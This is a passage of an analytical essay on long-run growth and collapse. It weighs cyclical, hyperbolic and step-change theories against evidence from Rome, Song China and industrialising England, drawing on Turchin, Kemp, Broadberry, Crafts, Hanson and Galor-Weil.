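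Conquest at first enriched Rome. After seizing the treasury of Macedon in 167 BCE, the Republic stopped taxing its citizens' property in Italy. Under the emperors conquest slowed, because the remaining neighbours were too poor to be worth taking or too strong to defeat. Revenue from a fixed territory then had to cover the yearly cost of garrisons that plunder had helped to fund. Emperors short of money put less silver in their coins. After the third-century crisis, Diocletian and Constantine enlarged the army and bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them. Some farmers abandoned their land, and the western empire had less to spend when the next invasions came.

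Peter Turchin, who came to history from population ecology, stresses population and the elite. In *Historical Dynamics* (2003), he reduced part of his theory to two equations:

growth of population = r × N × (1 − N/K)

growth of state reserves = ρ × N × (1 − N/K) − β × N

The first equation is the logistic curve from the debate about the origins of farming, where K is again the number of people the land can support. In the second, ρ sets the taxes the state collects and β is its spending per person. As the population grows, each person produces less surplus, so tax per person falls while spending per person stays the same. The state runs a deficit once N/K exceeds 1 − β/ρ. If β is a quarter of ρ, the deficit begins when the population passes three-quarters of K, while it is still growing.

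Turchin also assumes that a solvent state raises the carrying capacity (K) by keeping order and maintaining roads and canals. When the state's reserves run out, K falls, possibly below the existing population. War and hunger then reduce the population until there is a surplus to tax again.

Turchin and Sergey Nefedov's *Secular Cycles* (2009) sets out the full theory, which adds a struggle within the elite. Plentiful labour means low wages and high rents, so landowners prosper and multiply. The number of high offices grows more slowly than the number of candidates, so disappointed candidates turn to factions and eventually to armies. Civil war kills or ruins many of the elite, and the cycle can begin again. A full cycle takes two or three centuries.

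Turchin and Nefedov divide Roman history into two cycles, from 350 to 30 BCE and from 30 BCE to 285 CE. During the first, Italy became crowded, conquest enriched the nobility, many small farmers lost their land, and ambitious nobles competed for only two consulships a year. Senators killed the land reformer Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BCE, and a century of political violence followed. Augustus ended the violence, and the elite that remained was smaller and more obedient. The population grew again until the Antonine plague, which was followed by new civil wars and the third-century crisis.

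Luke Kemp, a researcher on collapse at Cambridge, gives rulers more of the blame in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which draws on more than 400 societies over five thousand years. A "Goliath" is a society held together by domination. It needs resources that rulers can seize (such as stored grain), weapons they can monopolise, and land that people cannot easily leave. Rome had taxable grain from Egypt and Africa, a professional army, and provinces hemmed in by sea and desert. As the elite takes more, inequality grows, along with corruption, rivalry within the elite and poor health among the lower classes. The weakened state then falls to a drought, plague or invasion that a fairer society might have survived. Kemp argues that many ordinary people lived better afterwards and that people in the former western empire grew taller.

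The skeletal evidence only partly supports Turchin's theory. If health began to improve in the second century, some three hundred years before the western empire ended, the end of the empire cannot have caused the improvement. Lower population density better explains the early gains. This fits his theory, but he would also expect wages and health to rise and fall together, and Jongman and colleagues found that they did not. Turchin has since turned to a project covering 15,119 skeletons from more than a hundred sites across Europe, a larger sample for checking this.

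Lead levels in the ice reach minima in the first century BCE and the third century CE, the two periods when Turchin's theory expects disorder. But two minima cannot establish a cycle, and fighting in the Spanish mining districts explains the first more directly. The debased coinage fits Tainter's theory, though a shortage of new mines would also have forced emperors to put less silver in each coin.

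Comparing two plagues gives better evidence that Rome had become fragile. The Antonine plague killed roughly 10% of the empire's people, according to an estimate quoted by McConnell and colleagues, and lead pollution stayed low for more than five centuries. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europeans, and lead pollution fell by half or more. In Greenland ice, it began to recover about twenty years after the plague arrived, but in Russian Arctic ice, which receives more German smoke, it did not grow again for over a century. The number of deaths alone cannot explain the difference between the two plagues. All these theories can, because in each of them Rome had less capacity to recover. But the change in currency or the exhaustion of the best mines can also explain it, so the comparison is suggestive but not decisive.

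### Evidence from hundreds of states

Anyone who looks for a cycle in the history of a single empire will probably find one, so researchers have begun to test theories of cycles on many states at once.

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found no sign that empires age, in the sense of becoming more likely to end in any given year as they get older. The lifetimes of 41 ancient empires followed an exponential curve with an average of about 220 years. This is the pattern we would expect if an empire's risk of ending were a little under half a percent every year, however long it had lasted.

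Marten Scheffer and colleagues, including Kemp, reached a different result in *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023). They studied a much larger sample of 324 premodern states and a second set from Seshat, a databank of past societies that Turchin helped to found. With survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study deaths, they calculated what share of the states that reached each age ended soon afterwards. This risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They suggested growing inequality, environmental damage and Tainter's complexity as possible causes, but we cannot tell from the states' ages alone which of these raised the risk.

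States that lasted only a few years are the least likely to have left records. Suppose that every state faces a constant 0.5% risk of ending each year, so that about 12% end within 25 years. If half of these are missing from the records, only about 6% of the known states will have ended that early, and the risk will appear to rise with age. Missing states could easily explain a low risk in the first few decades. They could explain a rise over two centuries only if historians had also overlooked many states that lasted a hundred years or more, which is less likely. There could also be a bias in the other direction. Weak states tend to end first, leaving survivors that are sturdier on average, so the measured risk may level off even though each state keeps growing more fragile.

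Deciding what counts as one state is a harder problem. The Roman Empire was about 190 years old when the Antonine plague struck, if we count from Augustus, and nearly 700 if we count from the Republic. Its western half ended in 476 and its eastern half in 1453. Counting each Chinese dynasty as a new state but Rome as a single one gives different lifetimes from doing the reverse. Many of these endings were changes of ruler, after which farmers and craftsmen carried on as before.

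The Seshat database is better suited to studying whether societies lose what they have built up. In 2018 Turchin and colleagues used it to compare 414 societies from 30 regions on 51 variables, including population, layers of government, writing and money. A single dimension accounted for about three-quarters of the differences, so these features mostly rise together. In 2022 they tested 17 possible causes of growing complexity and found that the best predictors were productive farming and military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons. These two factors explain the long rise of states better than their falls.

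The Seshat databank depends on scholars' decisions about very patchy evidence. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues withdrew a 2019 paper in *Nature* that used it to date the rise of moralising gods. Critics had shown that the paper treated missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence of their absence. A test of collapse could go wrong in the same way, because a society in crisis keeps fewer records.

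Buried coins have provided a more specific test of Turchin's theory. People hide money in dangerous times and usually dig it up again unless they die or flee, so unrecovered hoards indicate violence. The Roman census can be read to mean either that the citizen population of Italy fell in the first century BCE or that it more than doubled. In 2009 Turchin and the historian Walter Scheidel used hoards to choose between these readings. They fitted the relation between hoards and population to the years before 100 BCE, then used later hoards to infer that the population fell. This result is not independent evidence for the cycle, because the method assumes that violence goes with falling population, which is one of the theory's own claims.

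### Waves on a rising line

If population rises and falls in a regular 250-year wave around a trend that grows by 0.04% a year, each peak will be about 10% higher than the last. If the trend is flat, the peaks will be equally high. Population estimates for 1 CE are uncertain by as much as 75%, so nobody could distinguish the two cases by comparing one peak with the next. Over a thousand years, however, the growing trend rises by about half. Rome is useful here because its peak is far enough in the past to compare with later ones.

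| Evidence | Roman high point | First later period at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in Arctic ice | 17 BCE to the 160s CE | About 740 to 785, or after 1000 |
| Peat lead index | 50 BCE to 250 CE | 1300 to 1500 |
| Mediterranean wrecks | First century CE | None before 1500 |
| Size of the world's largest city | Plateau from about 100 BCE | No lasting rise until after 1800 |

In 2019, McConnell and colleagues wrote that lead in the ice first exceeded its Roman level for a sustained period between about 740 and 785. But in 2025 they wrote that this did not happen until the High Middle Ages, and cited their 2019 paper as support. Lead fell sharply again from about 815, so they may have decided later that the earlier surge was too short to count. Shipwrecks are weak evidence of the trend because medieval merchants used barrels.

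*The Punctuated Equilibrium Macropattern of World System Urbanization* (Harper 2017), the source of the last row, finds three bursts of growth in the size of the largest city: from 1600 to 1200 BCE, from 700 to 100 BCE and since 1800 CE. Between bursts, the size fluctuated around a steady average, which was higher after each burst. This would mean long plateaus separated by steps, with many cycles on each plateau. But Harper chose the start and end of each burst after looking at the data, which all but guarantees a good fit. He also added up the changes from century to century to make the steps clearer, but that sum only reproduces the original curve, shifted up or down. The size of the largest city also depends on how much food one government can bring to one place, so it measures political reach more than technology.

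The recovery is clearer in farming. *Recovery from multi‐millennial natural coastal hypoxia in the Stockholm Archipelago, Baltic Sea*, a seabed study, cites estimates that Europe's cropland more than doubled between 800 and 1300, though the estimates rely partly on McEvedy and Jones. After the Black Death, the population did not regain its earlier level until about 1500.

Particular techniques are the strongest evidence of a rising trend. By 1500 Europeans had windmills, mechanical clocks, blast furnaces and printing presses, none of which the Romans had. Some of these techniques, or the ideas for them, came from elsewhere. The eastern empire outlived the western one by almost a thousand years, scholars in the Islamic world built on Greek science, and China reached a technological peak under the Song dynasty. Unlike isolated Tasmania, western Europe could relearn lost techniques from its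 neighbours.

The recovery after Rome therefore supports the idea of cycles around a rising trend over that of cycles that prevent one. But "cycle" may be too strong a word, because after a dip in a regular wave, growth should run faster than the trend until the loss is recovered. DeLong's index of world technology shows no such catch-up. After its standstill from 150 to 800, it grew only about as fast as it had before. If growth had continued through those 650 years, the index would have been almost 50% higher in 1500. DeLong's rates are guesses for the whole world, but they look like a long delay, which is also the effect of early shocks in Roodman's model.

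### Collapse without end

Bostrom included recurrent collapse among his possible futures, and Rome is the usual model for it. The pattern would have to be extraordinarily regular to last. If each cycle carries a 5% chance of either extinction or a lasting escape from the pattern, the chance of getting through a hundred cycles with neither is about 0.6%. At a thousand years per cycle, a hundred cycles would take 100,000 years, which is short compared with the age of our species.

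None of the theories applied to Rome provides the mechanism Bostrom thought this future would need, which must always cause collapse but never extinction. Turchin's cycle, in its original form, requires a farming population that grows until it is poor, and falling birth rates have ended that condition in much of the world. Economists have proposed shorter cycles for industrial economies, known as long waves, but these alternate between faster and slower growth rather than causing collapse. In Tainter's theory, a society's returns to complexity can recover if it finds a new source of energy, so there is no permanent ceiling.

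Kemp thinks a future collapse would differ from Rome's because states are now so closely connected that they might fall together. Few people today could go back to farming if supplies failed, and governments own thousands of nuclear weapons. If he is right, the recovery after Rome is a poor guide to what would follow, because other regions had kept their cities, books and crafts when Rome fell.

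## Song China: early leadership without an industrial revolution

China was one of the regions that kept its cities, books and crafts after Rome fell. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), Chinese workshops printed books, made gunpowder weapons and smelted iron with coal, and merchants paid with paper money. If technological progress followed an exponential or hyperbolic curve, a society that far ahead should have industrialised first. But sustained industrial growth began in Britain, some six centuries later. Joseph Needham documented China's early lead and asked why the country lost it, which historians call the Needham question.

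### Growth without lasting gains in income

*China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2018) estimates Chinese income per person from the country's output. It multiplies farmland by average grain yield, adds indicators for industry and services, and divides the total by population. Most of its figures come from tax records, official histories and local gazetteers. The fall of dynasties leaves gaps from 1120 to 1400 and from 1620 to 1690.

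| Year | China | Britain | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 840 | – | – |
| 1020 | 997 | – | – |
| 1090 | 862 | 723 | – |
| 1120 | 833 | – | – |
| 1300 | – | 724 | 1,466 |
| 1400 | 991 | 1,045 | 1,570 |
| 1600 | 859 | 1,077 | 1,224 |
| 1700 | 1,089 | 1,563 | 1,344 |
| 1750 | 749 | 1,710 | 1,446 |
| 1850 | 600 | 2,997 | 1,306 |

(Income per person in 1990 dollars.)

Between 980 and 1120, China's total output grew by 0.87% a year, roughly fifteen to twenty times the usual preindustrial rate. But population grew just as fast, more than tripling. Income per person rose by almost a fifth in the first forty years, but that whole gain disappeared over the next hundred. Someone in 1020 who extended the recent trend would have forecast an income per person of about $1,530 for 1120, nearly twice the actual figure.

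Farmers did adopt better techniques. A rice variety from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, raised rice yields by about 18%, while wheat yields stayed the same. Because yields rose so little, most of the extra food must have come from new fields. The Song boom was therefore mainly an increase in the number of farmers and farms, as we would expect in a Malthusian economy.

The method could also have missed some progress. Broadberry and colleagues assume that textile output grew in line with population and food processing in line with farm output. If Song weavers had become twice as productive, the series would not show it.

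China's income relative to Europe's is less certain than the trend within China, because it depends on a single comparison of Chinese and British prices in 1840. Another group of researchers puts Chinese income in 1850 at $472 instead of $600. Scaling the whole series down to match would put China at about $680 in 1090, slightly below Britain. A different benchmark could therefore easily overturn Broadberry and colleagues' suggestion that Song China was the richest country in the world.

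### How much iron?

In *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries* (1962), Robert Hartwell argued that China made at least 75,000 tons of iron in 1078. He used two official lists of iron receipts, which earlier historians had taken for total production. Because the lists gave very different amounts for the same regions, he concluded that they covered separate parts of the industry and that each recorded a 10% tax. He multiplied the receipts by ten to get 35,638 tons from regulated works and 36,787 from private ones, then added 2,166 for missing entries. He thought untaxed output might have been equally large, for a total of 150,000 tons. He later settled on about 125,000, the figure that Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China*, a teaching page, still gives.

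To support the multiplication by ten, Hartwell pointed to Xuzhou, where officials expected 2,340 tons in 1084 but had recorded only 206 in 1078. Some of that gap may be real growth in the years between, which weakens the check. In a poem, the official Su Shi describes a search for coal near Xuzhou in January 1079, when the city was desperately short of firewood, and says that ironworkers there smelted with the coal.

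Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, calls Hartwell's method "seriously flawed" but finds his total, about 1.2 kg of iron per person, quite credible. Broadberry and colleagues instead use the historian Liu Sen's estimate of about 13,500 tons, or about 0.14 kg per person. Liu added up the iron that the government bought or used for coins, so his figure may leave out much of the iron in ploughs, pans and nails. The true total probably lies between the two estimates, but nobody can reliably say where.

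The dispute over iron output hardly affects estimates of Song income. In Broadberry and colleagues' sensitivity test, a 10% change in iron output changes total Song output by about 0.02%, so accepting Hartwell's largest figure would raise the total by only around 2%.

The evidence that Song ironworks used coal is much better than the evidence for how much iron they produced. Coal is so old that it contains no measurable carbon-14, which makes the radiocarbon dates of iron smelted with it far too early. Three cast-iron objects from the Song and the following Yuan period gave ages between 11,540 and 13,840 years, which would fit a fuel of about seven parts coal to three parts charcoal. Some of the carbon from coal may have entered the iron when founders remelted it for casting, but Wagner still thinks the large blast furnaces very probably burned coal or coke. In England, Abraham Darby first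 made a commercial success of coke smelting in 1709.

### An earlier peak in invention

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, has counted Chinese inventions from the fifth century BCE to the nineteenth century CE. *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (Jesus College, Cambridge, 2023), a report of one of his lectures, says his database has 10,350 entries drawn from Needham's volumes and a history by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Lessons of History* (2023), from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that he found a peak from the fourth century BCE to the sixth century CE, followed by one decline that lasted until the thirteenth century and another that lasted until the twentieth. The Song therefore falls within the first decline.

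That result is surprising for a dynasty famous for its technology, but Huang's counting method may partly explain it. He gives every invention the same weight, so printing counts no more than a minor improvement to a pump. His inventiveness score also depends on population figures. If it measures inventions per person, the tripling of population under the Northern Song would have cut the score by two-thirds even if the total number of inventions had stayed the same. A list of firsts also tends to favour early periods, because each thing can be invented only once.

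Even so, a fall in inventions per person would conflict with Kremer's simple model, which assumes that each person's contribution to technology stays the same. If Huang is right, China's growing population had to make up for declining inventiveness, and at some point it may have stopped doing so.

### Bursts that fade

The sociologist Jack Goldstone argues in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002) that many premodern economies had bursts of growth, in which population, living standards and urbanisation rose and technology improved. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China. On this view, the end of the Song boom is not unusual, and historians should instead explain why Britain's boom continued.

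The Song figures fit the pattern fairly well, although income rose only briefly. Qing China (1644–1911) fits it badly. Its population grew by 0.70% a year between 1690 and 1840, but income per person fell by about 0.34% a year because farmland did not keep up. These estimates, which did not exist when Goldstone wrote, count against one of his examples but support his broader claim that growth in total output need not lead to lasting growth in income per person.

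Goldstone (2015) says in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* that a theory of modern growth has to explain a sustained acceleration in national income per person, driven by innovation in energy, materials, transport and organisation together. By that standard, Song China's iron output in 1078, however large, was not enough to make an industrial revolution.

Goldstone's account describes what usually happens but doesn't explain what ended the Song burst. Conquest is the obvious candidate. The Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, took northern China in 1127, and the Mongols completed their conquest of the south in 1279. Two neighbouring northern prefectures had supplied more than three-quarters of the iron delivered to the state in 1078, so the invasions struck the centre of the iron industry.

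But income per person had already fallen back by 1120, before either conquest. The Jurchen also kept making iron. Archaeologists found more than 50 smelting sites around one twelfth-century mine in their homeland. By 1400 the population was much smaller than under the Song, but income per person was almost back to its 1020 level. *The traditional Chinese iron industry and its modern fate* reports Wagner's judgement that China had the largest and most efficient iron industry in the world until about 1700. Conquest can explain a huge loss of people and total output, but not why China did not industrialise in the two centuries of Ming rule after 1400.

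Changes in what the state bought may have mattered more to metalworking. The Ming official Qiu Jun estimated that his dynasty produced only 10–20% as much metal as the previous one. Broadberry and colleagues attribute the fall largely to a temporary drop in weapons production and a lasting drop in coin minting. Because the industry had grown by supplying armies and mints, its output could fall without any loss of ironmaking knowledge.

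### Examinations and rival states

Huang blames the state in a different way. From the late sixth century, Chinese emperors chose officials through written examinations, the *keju*. Huang argues that these drew talented men into government service and made their ideas more alike. He prefers the divided centuries between the Han and Sui dynasties (220–580). In ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, he calls this period China's "European moment" because rulers fought one another and educated people could move between them. According to Lawfare's *A Civilization of Exams*, a review of his book, Huang thinks China's technological decline began before the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), to which many scholars date it.

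Inventiveness in his count begins to fall at about the time the examinations begin. China was also reunified around then, so the count cannot separate the effects of examinations from those of political unity. Unity did not always prevent invention, since his thousand-year peak includes the four centuries of the Han empire. The Song also expanded the examinations while producing much of the technology behind the puzzle. With only three long eras to compare, almost any institution that changed in the sixth century would fit the timing equally well.

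Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, makes a related argument in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). Europe had many competing states but one community of scholars, who wrote to each other and read the same books. A thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another, and his ideas could spread even if he stayed. Mokyr also stresses useful knowledge, which includes both techniques and an understanding of why they work. Without that understanding, craftsmen soon run out of ways to improve a technique.

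The history of coal smelting gives some support to Mokyr. In the seventeenth century, Prince Rupert failed to smelt iron with coal in Sussex because tar fouled the furnace and sulphur made the iron brittle. A Swedish metallurgist described the attempt, Emanuel Swedenborg published part of the description in 1734, and a Swedish royal commission discussed the attempt in 1744 alongside Darby's success. The commission wrongly doubted that the method could go much further, but its discussion shows how knowledge of technical failures circulated between countries. Wagner finds no comparable record of how Song ironworkers dealt with the same problems, though such records may have perished.

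Competition between states cannot be enough alone to cause an industrial revolution. China's own divided period produced many inventions but did not lead to one, and the Song faced powerful rivals on its northern border throughout its existence. Mokyr's theory also requires the scholarly community, which neither income estimates nor a count of inventions can measure.

### Coal and colonies

Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China and Europe were still about equally prosperous around 1800. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain escaped this shortage, in his view, because it had coal close to its workshops and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. China's coal lay mostly in the north, far from the rich Yangzi Delta.

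Income estimates suggest that the Yangzi Delta fell behind earlier than Pomeranz first argued. In the early nineteenth century, the Delta was about 75% richer than China as a whole. Even if it had always been that far ahead, Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium had all overtaken it by the first half of the eighteenth century. Pomeranz now accepts a date between 1700 and 1750. The earlier date does not refute his explanation, but it makes American cotton a less likely cause of the original gap, since British mills used little of it before the late eighteenth century.

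His argument about land fits the Qing decline. Farmland per person fell from a peak of about 0.6 hectares under the Northern Song to about 0.2 by the late Qing, and better yields did not make up the difference. The argument fits the Song less well, because the Song had far more land per person and was already smelting with coal in the north, near its capital. Coal was therefore not sufficient for industrialisation, though it may have been necessary.

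The important difference may be how people used the coal. In *On Great Divergence, Great Convergence, Industrial Revolution, and California School*, Goldstone stresses that Europeans began to use fossil fuel for motive power as well as heat. Song ironworkers burned coal for heat and often drove their bellows with water wheels. Pomeranz adds a reason for the difference. English miners needed to pump water out of their pits, which made even crude steam engines useful at a site where fuel was cheap, while the mines of northern China were mostly dry.

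### Does the largest population take off first?

In 1840 China had 412 million people and Great Britain 18 million, yet the average income in Britain was about four times that in China. These figures come close to refuting the theory that a country's growth depends only on how many people within it can exchange ideas.

Kremer's model pools the populations of all regions in contact, so it treats China and Europe as parts of a single Old World population. Gunpowder and paper reached Europe from China, so Chinese inventors contributed ideas that British inventors later used. The model implies that the take-off should happen somewhere in the Old World rather than in the Americas or Australia, and it did. The take-off dates in Roodman's simulations ranged over thousands of years, so a gap of six centuries between Song furnaces and British factories would be unremarkable in his version of the model.

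This is a good reply, but it means the model predicts much less. A forecaster in 1078 who knew the size of the world's population could not have used it to predict which region would industrialise, or in which century. Accepting the reply also means treating every difference between Britain and China as a random shock, although historians most want to explain those differences.

Societies in contact can also develop the same material in different ways. China entered the Iron Age long after western Asia and Europe, but its smiths learned to cast iron almost as soon as they had it, many centuries before Europeans did. China also gave up an early lead in finance when the Ming government's paper money ended in hyperinflation and silver replaced it. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas argues from such differences that many paths were open other than the one that led to British industry.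 He writes that the importance of earlier technologies depends on what held industrialisation back. His candidates include coal, a large population, basic manufacturing techniques, printing, a culture of improvement and a long enough peace. Song China had at least the first four, so those four were not enough.

Coal smelting also shows how incomplete the connection between China and Europe was. Kremer's and Roodman's models assume that a new idea is available to everyone at once. If that had been true of the Xuzhou ironworkers' methods, English ironmasters could have switched from charcoal to coal in the eleventh century, instead of working out how to do it themselves more than six hundred years later.

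## The Industrial Revolution: a step or the continuation of a curve

English ironmasters learned to smelt with coal in the eighteenth century, and factories, steam engines and railways followed within a few generations. If world output had been following a hyperbola for thousands of years, growth had to become fast eventually, and the fact that it did so around 1800 needs no special explanation. If the Industrial Revolution was a step change, some obstacle to growth disappeared and growth moved from one fairly steady rate to another. England is a good place to compare these views because historians know more about its wages and population since the Middle Ages than about those of most other countries.

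### When English growth began

Nobody recorded the total output of medieval England. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, therefore estimated productivity between 1250 and 1870 from the real wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population. Wages alone would be misleading, because plague raised them by leaving each survivor more land to work with. Their simplest model allows for this:

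log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.70 × log population

The figure of 0.70 comes from comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s, after the Black Death. The comparison skips the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. If population falls by 10% and productivity stays the same, the equation implies that wages rise by about 8%. Any rise beyond that counts as productivity growth.

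The English population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Wages then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both were nearly the same as in 1300, so productivity could hardly have changed. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which could happen only if productivity was growing.

Bouscasse and colleagues then added capital to the model and finally let land become less important after 1760.

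| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to early 1800s | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 (preferred) | 0% | 2% | 5% |

(Productivity growth per decade.)

Productivity growth starts around 1600 in all three models, but their estimates of how much it sped up after 1810 differ. In 1560, most of the energy in England and Wales came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which require land to grow food or trees. By 1850, coal supplied 92% of the energy. The preferred model treats this shift away from land-based energy as a change in the structure of the economy, separate from productivity growth. That is reasonable accounting, but steam power is itself technology, so the preferred estimate of 5% is probably too low as a measure of technological progress.

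The date when growth began is fairly uncertain. Bouscasse and colleagues find 1600 the most likely date, but in the simplest model the probability that growth began before 1680 is only 73%. Growth therefore probably began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which many economists credit with making property secure.

Their method also cannot distinguish growth that sped up in steps from growth that sped up gradually. They allowed the growth rate to change exactly twice, once between 1550 and 1800 and once in 1810, so a gradual acceleration would also have appeared as two steps. Their estimate of zero growth before 1600 does not refute Kremer's model either. The world population figures he used imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500. At that rate, English productivity would have risen by only about 15% in 350 years, and Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge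 that growth this slow is within their margin of error.

### A smaller break around 1800

Economists used to think that British growth sped up sharply in the 1780s. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that output per person rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut the estimates of growth heavily, and restated their case in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (Crafts and Harley, 1992). Wrigley (2003) reports in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that, on Crafts's figures, output per person rose by only 29% over the same period. That lowers the estimated annual growth rate from about 0.9% to about 0.36%, hardly more than the 0.31% that Crafts estimated for 1700 to 1760.

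The revision barely changed the estimated size of the economy in the mid-nineteenth century. Slower growth up to that point means the economy must have started out larger, and Wrigley calculates that national output in 1760 was about 60% higher than Deane and Cole had thought. Britain had therefore pulled ahead of most of Europe before the factories appeared, and historians have to look for the cause in earlier centuries.

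Growth in total output rose from 0.69% a year in 1700–60 to 1.32% in 1780–1801, mainly because population was growing faster. This matters because Roodman's and Hanson's models describe total output, which can grow faster even when average income grows no faster than before.

Newer data broadly support the revision. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2019) estimates that total factor productivity grew 0.19% a year between 1801 and 1830, compared with an older estimate of 1.3%. The famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy at first. He estimates that steam power added at most 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Within industry the change was larger. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts finds that industrial workers' productivity grew faster than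 he and others had believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed.

*Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) fitted straight trends to annual estimates of output per person in England before 1700 and in Britain afterwards.

| Period | Trend growth per year |
|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% |
| After 1822 | 1.03% |

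Growth was quite fast for 44 years, fell by two-thirds and stayed low for more than a century, and then nearly quadrupled. This pattern fits neither a single step nor a smooth hyperbola. Crafts and Mills chose the dates of the breaks by eye, guided by historians' accounts. They mention another team that allowed two breaks in the British record and dated them to 1582 and 1853. The figures clearly show that growth sped up between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, but not how many steps it took.

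No one in 1750 could have been sure that English growth would last. In Wrigley's account, England was following the Netherlands about a century behind. In 1700 about 34% of Dutch people lived in towns of at least 5,000, a higher share than in England a hundred years later. But the Dutch economy then stopped growing, and the urban share fell to 29.5% by 1800. Until coal changed how people produced energy, English growth looked much like the bursts Goldstone describes in other premodern economies, which usually faded.

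### Hanson's growth modes

A new sector can grow fast for a long time before it has much effect on total output. If 99% of an economy grows by 0.1% a year and the other 1% grows by 2%, total output grows by only about 0.12% in the first year.

| Year | New sector's share | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 6% | 0.22% |
| 200 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 300 | 74% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 95% | 1.9% |

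Neither sector's growth rate rises, but the growth rate of the total rises about sixteenfold as the new sector's share increases. Until growth levels off at 2%, someone who sees only the last column might conclude that the total is growing hyperbolically.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, applied this idea to two million years of world output. He described the total as a sum of exponentials:

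output = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is the doubling time of one growth mode, and each c sets that mode's initial size. Three modes fitted poorly because output growth had sped up too gradually in recent centuries, so he added a fourth. He preferred a different version with only three modes, in which the transition from one to the next can be gradual or sudden.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
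|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the preferred version, farming replaces foraging quickly, which makes sense because the two compete for land and labour. Industry replaces farming much more slowly. Hanson suggests that they helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools. He also looked for something that was growing at the modern pace before the rest of the economy, and found that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output was doubling only about once a century. He offers this as weak evidence that industrial growth depended on networks of specialists sharing knowledge.

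His preferred version misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the data are least reliable for the foraging era, where his model is simplest. The growth rate for that era rests mainly on two population figures, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about four million at the end of the ice age. Connecting them with one exponential gives a doubling time of about 230,000 years, however the population changed in between.

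To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. Farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as foraging output, and industrial output doubles about 145 times as fast as farming output. For a third comparison, he used the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of foraging populations, a factor of about 150. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. He thought that mode might arrive within a century.

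The three results agree closely, but only two of them come from transitions within the human economy, and Hanson concedes that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output. The 6.3-year doubling time is also an extrapolation. It implies growth of almost 12% a year, but world output grew by only 4.9% a year even in its postwar boom. Comparing the 15-year doubling time he gives for the recent economy with farming's 860 years would make the next doubling time about three months. The ratios from his simple sum give anything from under three weeks to four years.

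The predicted timing is no more reliable. Under the preferred version, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did. Both dates had passed by the time he revised the paper.

### How slow accumulation can produce a takeoff

Hanson's equations describe separate modes but do not explain why a new one begins. He suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size. Oded Galor and David Weil offered a more detailed explanation in 2000, in what economists now call unified growth theory.

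They begin with Kremer's loop between population and ideas, then add parents' decisions about schooling. Schooling takes time and money, and when work stays the same for generations, a child can learn it by watching. But when technology changes quickly, education helps people adapt to tools and methods their parents never used, so it becomes worth the time and money. Educated people in turn improve technology faster, which makes schooling even more valuable.

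Suppose that technology improves by 0.1% a year for every 100 million people, and that parents begin to pay for schooling once progress exceeds 0.5% a year. Suppose also that schooling adds 0.8 points of growth for every point by which progress exceeds that threshold. The growth rate g for a population of P hundred million is then

g = 0.1 × P, up to g = 0.5

g = 0.1 × P + 0.8 × (g − 0.5), above it

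Technology improves by 0.4% a year with 400 million people, 0.5% with 500 million, 1% with 600 million and 1.5% with 700 million. Each additional 100 million people adds 0.1 percentage points to the growth rate up to the threshold of 500 million, and 0.5 points after that. In Galor and Weil's full model the change can be more drastic, because a large enough population makes it impossible for the economy to stay in a state of slow progress and no schooling.

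As in Kremer's account of the fertility decline, parents eventually have fewer children and spend more on each, but here they do so because education has become more valuable.

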